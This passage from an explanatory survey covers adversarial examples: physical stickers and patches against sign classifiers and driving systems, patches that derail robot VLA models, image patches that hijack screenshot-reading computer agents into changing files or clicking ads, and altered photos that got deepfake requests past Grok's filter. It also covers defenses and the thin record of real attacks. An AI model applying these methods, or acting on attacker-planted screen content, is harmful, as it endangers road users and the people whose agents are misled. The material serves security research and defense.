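To attack with a solid object, the attacker changes its surface colors. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel in a simulated picture is a weighted sum of surface colors plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise and printing errors. They then 3D-printed a turtle designed to look like a rifle to an ImageNet classifier and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and identified the turtle in two. It labeled a baseball designed to look like an espresso as "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs.

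Covering more views generally requires a larger alteration. This is one reason why attacks on physical objects are often visible.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied the same idea to real road signs. They combined simulated views with photographs taken at different distances and angles, and minimized

$$\lambda\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[J\left(f(x+T(M\delta)),\, y^*\right)\right]$$

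The mask $M$ restricts the change $\delta$ to chosen parts of the sign, and $T$ fits the change to the view in photograph $x$. The middle term penalizes colors a printer can't produce. For each color in the design, it multiplies the distances to all printable colors, so a color that matches any of them adds no penalty. The last term is the classifier's loss for the target label.

Black and white stickers, shaped to pass for street art, made a classifier misread a real stop sign as "speed limit 45". The classifier made this error in every still photograph taken from 15 positions up to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of sampled frames from a phone camera in a car moving at up to 20 mph. Against a second classifier, the attack succeeded in 80% of the photographs and 87.5% of the frames.

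However, the attackers had built both classifiers themselves and had their weights. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they varied the crop, the targeted attack's success rate fell to about 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. In some positions the margin was narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

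A car must also find the sign before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera instead of on each object, reports that Lu and colleagues showed that leading detectors still recognized the stop signs with stickers. But by December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, three of the four people who had seen no need to worry in July, had made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, though only with large alterations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, 2017).

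### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up trying to hide the change. Their attack replaces one area of the image completely and leaves the rest alone. They looked for a patch $p$ that solves

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log P(y^* \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes the patch into image $x$ at a random location $l$, after a random rotation and rescaling $t$. Because the average also covers many different images, the attacker doesn't need to know what scene the patch will appear in. Someone could publish a patch for others to print.

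In a demonstration by Brown and colleagues, a classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In their digital tests, an ordinary picture of a toaster at the same size was much less effective than the patch. They think the patch works because the classifier outputs only one label for the whole scene, based on the most prominent thing in it. They expected an object detector to detect both the banana and a toaster where the patch is.

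The attack was weaker without access to the model. On a third-party phone app, the printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

A patch also exceeds the budgets used for most defenses. A 50-by-50-pixel patch covers about 5% of a 224-by-224 image but can change it by an ℓ2 distance of up to 87, about seven times the maximum under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Patches can fool VLMs too, although a patch optimized for a single view rarely works in the physical world. NVIDIA made such a patch for its traffic-light example and found it so sensitive to exact placement that it would be unlikely to work as a real sticker. Its guide recommends expectation over transformation (EOT) for attackers who need a more robust patch.

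### From a misread frame to a driving decision

A driving system processes many frames before it acts, so an error in one frame may have no effect on the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that hide stop signs affect the car's driving. They printed full-size signs for five combinations of attack and detector, filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 meters away, and recorded how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then fed these rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking.

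The attacks made the detectors miss the stop sign in up to 71.2% of cases, but the simulated car never ran one at 25, 30 or 35 mph. Data from the attack with the highest miss rate, by Eykholt and colleagues, help explain why.

| Distance | Unaltered sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
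| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is an average over nine distance ranges, including five in which the detector couldn't detect even a clean sign. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66.4%. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points, almost all within the last 10 meters.

Other attacks had more effect, but not at the distances where the car must detect the sign to stop in time. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 meters to stop. Under one attack, a newer version of YOLO still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters away. The car covers those 5 meters in 0.37 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all seven would be less than one in ten million.

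Frames aren't independent in practice, because neighboring ones look alike and an attack that works on one will often work on the next. The simulation dropped detections at random, so it may underestimate how often an attack hides a sign for long enough. Wang and colleagues also showed that attackers can adapt, by redesigning the attacks around the distances at which braking decisions happen and the sign's apparent size at those distances. In simulation, this raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%.

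Later frames are less able to correct an error in steering. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Sato and colleagues showed that patches on the road can make an automated lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver has time to react.

Newer driving systems use one network to turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. For one planner, the share of cases with a dangerously short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On a single log that the paper examines in detail, the patches caused more frontal collisions but never made the car leave the road or drive the wrong way. Zini and colleagues cite another attack, on VLMs used for driving, that changed the planned path in 70% of physical trials. A changed path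 is closer to real harm than a misread sign, though the new path may still be safe.

### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed stickers on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

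The team tested 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign, driving each one three times. The attack succeeded on every drive in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The two successful combinations used different attacks on the stop sign function of the same car. No attack hid a speed limit sign from any car.

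Part of the explanation may be that most of these cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but these systems store a sign until the car has passed its location.

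This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has five separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability 0.5. Hiding a real sign requires success all five times, which has a probability of $0.5^5$, or 3.1%. Making the car register a false sign requires at least one success, which has a probability of $1-0.5^5$, or 96.9%. Counting frames would score both attacks at 50%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50 to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

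Memory can't be the whole explanation. The car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly from public detectors to the cars' own software.

The team drove at only 5 mph, the speed limit in the rooftop parking structure used for the tests. This gave the cars far more frames to detect a sign than at normal speed, so the tests may understate the danger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But that figure includes every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

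The tests also measured only whether the sign appeared on the car's display. A success meant that a driver who relied on the display would miss the sign, but it did not show that a car would drive through an intersection. The road tests did not include false signs, which memory makes more dangerous.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that controls a robot according to a written instruction. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a design in which a final component converts the language model's output into movements. An attacker can place a patch in the robot's view without changing the instruction. The paper's goal is to find one patch that works across different times, viewpoints and scenes.

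A patch that stays in view can impair a robot more than it impairs a car approaching a stop sign, because the robot usually has to get a series of movements right. A robot that completes each of ten movements 99% of the time finishes about 90% of its tasks. If a patch lowers the success rate of each movement to 90%, the robot finishes about 35%.

Studies differ in how much access they assume the attacker has. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows neither the model's overall architecture nor which robot arm it controls. Their patch shifts the vectors that represent the image away from their normal values and makes them match the instruction less closely. The patch substantially increased failures on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, and the team's own defense reduced this effect.

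In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the first part of a task, after which the patch must stay unchanged for the rest. They place the patch where the model's attention is strongest and design it to make the robot lose track of the objects named in the instruction and move along more curved paths. The patch significantly reduced task success in simulation and on real robots.

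Making a robot fail is much easier than making it take an action the attacker chose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attempts the latter with a natural-looking patch. It considers both attackers who have the model's weights and attackers who can only submit images and instructions and observe the planned movements. Query-only access is more realistic for a commercial robot, though an owner could still refuse to let strangers query it.

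### Agents that read screenshots

Software agents that operate a computer usually take a screenshot, decide what to click or type, and repeat. An attacker may control only part of the screen, such as a banner ad or a product photo, but no printer or camera degrades the pixels. Resizing and changes in page layout can still interfere with the attack.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) introduced malicious image patches designed for these screenshots. *AgentHijack* (2026) traces such an attack through to its effects on the computer. The user gives the agent a harmless task, and the agent visits a page where the attacker controls one visible region. The patch has to change what the VLM writes, the software around the model has to turn that text into a valid action, and the action then has to work on the computer. An attack counts as a full success only if the system's final state shows the damage, such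 as a changed configuration file, a stopped service or a sensitive file made ready for theft.

A patch causes harm only if it changes the model's answer, the new answer contains a valid command and the command works. If 80% of patches changed the answer, 70% of those answers contained a valid command and 60% of those commands worked, only about 34% of attempts would cause harm. Counting every changed answer as harmful would more than double that figure. The experiments in *AgentHijack* took place in a test environment, and the attackers computed each patch on the same model they attacked, so the results don't show how well such patches would transfer to a private model.

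One successful attack on a software agent can lead to further errors. If the agent clicks the attacker's link, it may open a page that the attacker controls entirely, and the next screenshot then contains whatever the attacker wants. An agent may also act on a single screenshot, whereas a car's camera captures the same sign many times before the car has to brake.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) studied attacks on agents that choose between listings. It ran one such agent, SeeAct, through complete tasks on 13 websites and altered one listing's image at a single decision point. The attack succeeded least often on home-services sites, where listings often have small thumbnails and users tend to ask for attributes the agent has to find in the text, such as a babysitter's experience. The paper's main comparison with earlier attacks used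 page layouts the attacker had optimized for, and a separate test covered new layouts.

### Readable text, decoys and optimized pixels

An attacker can also mislead an agent with content that anyone could read. *AdInject* (2025) delivered its attacks as ordinary pop-up ads, with no access to the model and no optimized pixels. In simulated shopping and browsing tasks, a basic agent clicked the ad more than 60% of the time in many settings. With GPT-4o, now an old model, the rate exceeded 90% in some settings. Clicking an ad is only the start of an attack, so these rates aren't comparable with rates of completed harm.

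*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) added ordinary-looking decoy icons to a screenshot, without written commands or optimized noise, and counted a success when the agent clicked outside the correct element. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the control that would have kept an accessibility checker running.

Readable text and decoys are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the model correctly recognizes what is in the image but responds to it badly. This distinction affects which defenses work. Misleading text can affect any model that can read, so the attacker doesn't need to make the attack transfer between models. But a person can also see the text, and a developer can extract it with ordinary text-recognition software and check it for instructions. That check would miss altered pixels in a product photo, and training a vision encoder to resist small pixel changes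 would not stop it from reading a false sign or a deceptive ad.

### Confirmation, second sources and permissions

Some safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm important actions, limit the damage without making the model more robust. Confirmation works only if the user sees the original evidence, such as the product page and the price, because a summary written by the deceived model would repeat its mistake. Automated checks have the same problem. In one example from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which proposes a security design for computer-use agents, an altered image made the model click on a particular drug instead of a link to a database of natural products. The model's stated reason was that the drug counted as a natural product, and a redundancy check allowed the click.

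A second source of information helps if the attacker hasn't altered that source too. A second camera running the same model would still record the same sticker. Radar could detect a stopped car that a patch had hidden from the camera, but it can't read a stop sign. A stored map would be more useful for that. A web agent can compare the screenshot with the page's underlying text, which stays the same when an attacker alters only pixels. This wouldn't expose a real ad, because the ad appears in both. In *AdInject*, GPT-4o clicked the ad more than 90% of the time even when it received a text description of the page along with the screenshot.

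Developers can also limit what a model can do. A traffic system that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject the answer "eject" in NVIDIA's example, but it would still accept a false "go". An agent without permission to stop services or read private files couldn't carry out those attacks in *AgentHijack*, whatever the patch made the model write. But a shopping agent could still buy the wrong watch, because its user has authorized it to buy watches.

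## Records of real attacks, and what scale changes

In all the trials so far, the attackers were researchers. There is much less evidence about criminals, who often have easier ways to get what they want.

### The case that the threat is overstated

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most research on defenses doesn't address attacks that real people would carry out. They found well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only within a small ℓp budget. They then listed what real attackers can do.

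| What the attacker may submit | Example | Status in 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A given input, changed invisibly | None found | – |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match | In use: pirates crop the video or film a screen |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera and doesn't alarm the guards | Proposed |
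| Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam and malware | In use for decades |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Demonstrated |

Researchers looked for a product or service that an attacker could exploit only with invisible changes, and couldn't find one. People watching pirated content will tolerate an odd border around the picture, and a spammer designs an image from scratch, so neither the pirate nor the spammer needs invisible changes. Subtlety can delay discovery, but an attacker who can't keep a change subtle can make a bigger one.

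The popular examples were also unconvincing. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A forged check that fools only the software will fail when a bank teller looks at it.

An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Defenses often make this easier, because they tend to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The robust model MeanSparse misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker would need to submit about 16 on average to get an error, compared with about 200 for the best ordinary model.

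Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with this part. He argued that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In an example the paper reproduces, one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

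MeanSparse gives a similar answer. It loses 5.9 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with the best ordinary model and gains about 75 points under attack, if the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong. The two models make equally many errors when the share $p$ of adversarial images satisfies

$$5.9\,(1-p) = 75.3\,p$$

which gives $p$ = 7.3%. If only one image in a million were adversarial, each misread adversarial image would have to do about 78,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake to justify the defense. That might be true of a scanner that looks for weapons, but it is hard to believe of an app that sorts holiday photographs.

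Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) add in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine can't distinguish small changes from large ones, so both affect security equally. On this view, the size of a change matters only if a person also looks at the image.

### What has turned up outside research

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made defenses against adversarial machine learning a priority. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients.

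The researchers then got data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades. Their project page shows screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages.

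A case record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, appears to describe the same pages. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of that record, lists how often phishers used each of eleven tricks. They changed the style of the company's name 25 times, blurred the logo 23 times and cropped it 20 times. The counts total 147, so if the sample was the same 100 pages, some pages used more than one trick. These changes evaded the component that compares logos, but other parts of the detection system caught the pages.

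These pages are called "adversarial examples" in the record, which fits Gilmer and colleagues' broad definition of any input designed to cause a mistake. Attacks are common by that definition, but much harder to find under the narrower one used in most research, which requires a small change to the input.

A much larger study also found mostly crude methods. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors on real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, with 451,514 pages in the main dataset. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that phishers had removed logos and login forms, changed colors, or written "FACEBOOK" in capitals. The team also added computed perturbations to logos, which undermined the detectors that rely on logos. Phishers could have used these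 perturbations too, but they had little need to because the simple changes worked.

Evidence about what practitioners think is more anecdotal. Apruzzese and colleagues say their paper grew out of a 2022 seminar that opened with results from an extensive survey of machine-learning practitioners. Industry participants repeatedly remarked that "real attackers guess", and practitioners apparently did not see most attacks in the research literature as a problem. These impressions from a seminar don't show what share of companies hold that view or have looked for attacks.

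Attackers may guess because it takes less time and effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who cares about time might prefer the third-placed team's approach, although it ranks lower by number of queries, the usual measure in research. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

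More recent papers haven't changed this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that detects network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting an independent search. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described real-world attacks like theirs as a future possibility.

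### Why missing records settle little

A model that misreads an adversarial image returns a normal answer, without the error message a crashed program would leave. Even if someone notices that the answer is wrong, it looks like any other mistake. Suppose a service processes a billion images a day, gets 1% of them wrong by accident, and receives 1,000 adversarial images. If every attack succeeds, the service makes about 10 million ordinary mistakes that day and 1,000 caused by attackers.

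The phishing studies could easily have missed such attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that the detector was uncertain about, so their experts would never have seen a phishing page that made the model confidently wrong, as a successful adversarial example can. Ji and colleagues did include confident failures, but people classified them by eye, which is a good way to spot a missing logo but a poor way to detect a faint perturbation.

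Crude attacks are also more likely to leave evidence because people can recognize them. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies. Researchers know about these messages because the recipients spotted and reported them. A shopper whose assistant recommends the wrong watch because of an attack may not notice anything to report.

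Operators may not be looking for attacks, either. Talluri found no field studies of adversarial incidents in production among the nine sources he reviewed, and he argues that no academic lab currently monitors deployed systems at the scale such studies require. Zhang and colleagues reported their attacks to xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and offered to wait two months before publishing. They received no response, though xAI may still have acted on the report.

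None of this is evidence that hidden attacks are happening, since the record would be empty if attacks were rare or if nobody recognized them. How much an empty record rules out depends on the chance that an attack gets noticed and recorded. If that chance were one in a thousand, the probability of having no record would be about 90% after 100 attacks, but less than 0.01% after 10,000. So even with poor monitoring, an empty record makes a very large number of attacks unlikely, though a few hundred could easily go unrecorded. Nobody knows the real chance, so the records can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

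### What vision-language models change

Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial examples were mostly a curiosity for a decade, and that stickers and other simple methods often worked just as well. They argue that chatbots have changed this. When someone asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real, both the user and the model look at it. A visible change would warn the user, so the attacker benefits directly from one that people can't see.

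This answers Serban and colleagues well, because their argument considers only the machine, but it only partly answers Gilmer and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues admit that attentive users could spot some of their altered images, and that an attack can succeed even if it fools only some users. A dishonest seller can also choose which product photograph to alter. Under the 2018 classification, most of these attackers need only an image that looks ordinary, even if someone could tell it from the original. Small ℓ∞ budgets therefore still describe the threat imperfectly, but much better than they did for stop signs.

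Easier methods exist here too. A seller can write false claims in the product description, and someone spreading a rumor can fake a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. An altered image has advantages over both. The model actually gives the answer, so anyone who repeats the question may get the same result, and the seller can plausibly deny having done anything.

Attackers may also turn to harder methods once a company blocks the easy ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, people got Grok to generate millions of sexual deepfakes in late 2025, mostly of women, simply by asking. X, the platform that hosts Grok, then introduced stricter filters for pictures of women, which gave attackers a reason to use adversarial examples. In the researchers' tests, altered photographs got most of the blocked requests past the filter. Zhang and colleagues don't report that anyone outside research has done this.

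### Alerts among a billion images

A large platform could use a detector to find adversarial images. Suppose it receives a billion images a day and one in a million is adversarial, for a total of 1,000. The detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the detection rate is generous because detectors have done badly against attackers who know about them.

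| | Adversarial | Ordinary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images per day | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | about 1,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 50 | about 999,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. If checking an alert takes ten seconds, checking all of them takes about 2,800 hours a day, which would require roughly 350 people working eight-hour shifts. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million, a thousand times lower than it is.

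Even showing that a detector meets such a standard would be difficult. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the phishing detector Phishpedia caught 57% of a sample of phishing pages but also flagged 16% of legitimate ones. Another, PhishIntention, caught 49% and flagged none of 2,500 legitimate pages. But zero false alarms in 2,500 independent tests would still be consistent with a true rate of about 0.12%, which is higher than the rate in the example. The legitimate pages were monthly snapshots of just 100 websites, so they weren't independent and provide even less evidence.

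A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, leaving about 900 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. In practice, a grainy or heavily compressed photograph could set off both, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The detector's alerts are more often correct where attacks are more common. If one in a thousand images were adversarial, it would produce about 950,000 correct alerts and a million false ones. A platform could therefore use the detector only where an attacker has something to gain, such as on new product listings or images that many users ask a chatbot to check.

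### Repeated attempts and private tests

Scale also helps attackers, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

A defense that stops 95% of attempts can still fail against one persistent person, whose first success would come, on average, on the twentieth attempt.

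Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose the model can always be fooled on 5% of pictures and never on the rest. Then 60 attempts on one randomly chosen picture would succeed only 5% of the time, the same as a single attempt. An attacker who learns from each failure, or switches to another source or target image, can do better, but the service can also become suspicious of someone who submits many similar images. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites studies that reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but argues that such attacks are less effective on real cloud services and that common mistakes had inflated the earlier results.

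Many attackers can test their images in private. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this through a developer interface or a private social media account, then publish only an image that works. The published attack's chance of success could be close to 100% even if most of the private attempts failed. It can still fail because a model's answers can vary and the public service may run a different version from the one the attacker tested.

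Some systems make private testing difficult. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as having several layers, the first of which were meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Because the system's decisions drew on several layers and were not immediate, a spammer would have had trouble working out what had triggered them. An attacker who sends an image to a chatbot, by contrast, can see within seconds how it interpreted the image, often in detail.

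### Shared encoders

Many VLMs use the same encoder or similar ones, so an attacker might also be able to use one altered photograph to mislead a chatbot, a shopping assistant and a content filter from different companies.

This weakens the common precaution of checking a model's answer with a second system. If an attack fools each of two models 10% of the time and they fail independently, it fools both 1% of the time. If they have the same encoder and fail on the same images, it fools both 10% of the time, so the second model adds no protection. Commercial models probably fall between these two cases. Even a web search can fail in the same way, as Google's reverse image search did in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

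Adding a check that doesn't depend on the image is more useful than adding another vision model. Such a check might use the age of an account, the address of a website or a seller's history, none of which changes when someone alters pixels. Facebook's layers of defense combined machine learning with other techniques, and a spammer had to get past all of them.

Shared components could also help a fix spread quickly. If many companies switched to a more robust CLIP encoder such as FARE, their products would all become harder to attack, although attackers would then concentrate on the encoder's remaining weaknesses.

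### Safeguards around the model

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defenders should weigh the cost of each attack and each defense, and that a defense can be worthwhile even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common in practice. This is compatible with the demand for adaptive attacks in tests of defenses, because those attacks show whether a defense has removed the weakness, while a cheap defense that an expert could break may still stop most criminals. However, an expert who breaks it could publish a tool that lets attackers with limited knowledge break it too.

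Human review works well for a blurred logo but less well for an adversarial image, because a reviewer who sees only the picture has no reason to object to it. The reviewer needs to see the model's interpretation next to the picture, which is another reason for models to explain their reasoning, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Even with explanations, nobody can review a billion images, so human checks have to focus on decisions that would be hard or impossible to undo.

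A more general way to check an image would be for the camera to sign it cryptographically when taking the picture. The signature would tie the file to that device, and any later change to the pixels would invalidate the signature. Zhang and colleagues call this a hypothetical solution. Ordinary cropping and compression also change pixels, so a practical system would have to verify permitted edits. A genuine photograph of a printed adversarial patch would also have a valid signature. As long as most honest pictures have no signature, a platform can't treat a missing one as a sign of an attack.

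Limiting a model's authority doesn't require recognizing the attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms could restrict how widely a model's answers spread, label them as possibly manipulated, or send out retractions when an answer turns out to be false. These measures reduce what an attacker gains from a successful image, as narrow permissions do for software agents. They also make the model less useful to everyone else. If every answer from a fact-checking service carries a warning, users may soon ignore the warnings, the answers or both.

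### Standards and law

NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning gives developers and regulators common terms for attacks, such as "evasion", and for mitigations. The taxonomy helps a company describe which attacks its system can resist, but it doesn't require the system to resist them.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Talluri reports that Panfili and colleagues carried out the first systematic analysis of how the article's wording relates to machine-learning researchers' terms, and identified legal challenges in turning it into standards. One likely difficulty is that robustness to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness to another, so a usable standard would have to specify the threat model and the strength of the test.

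An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of these duties to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).
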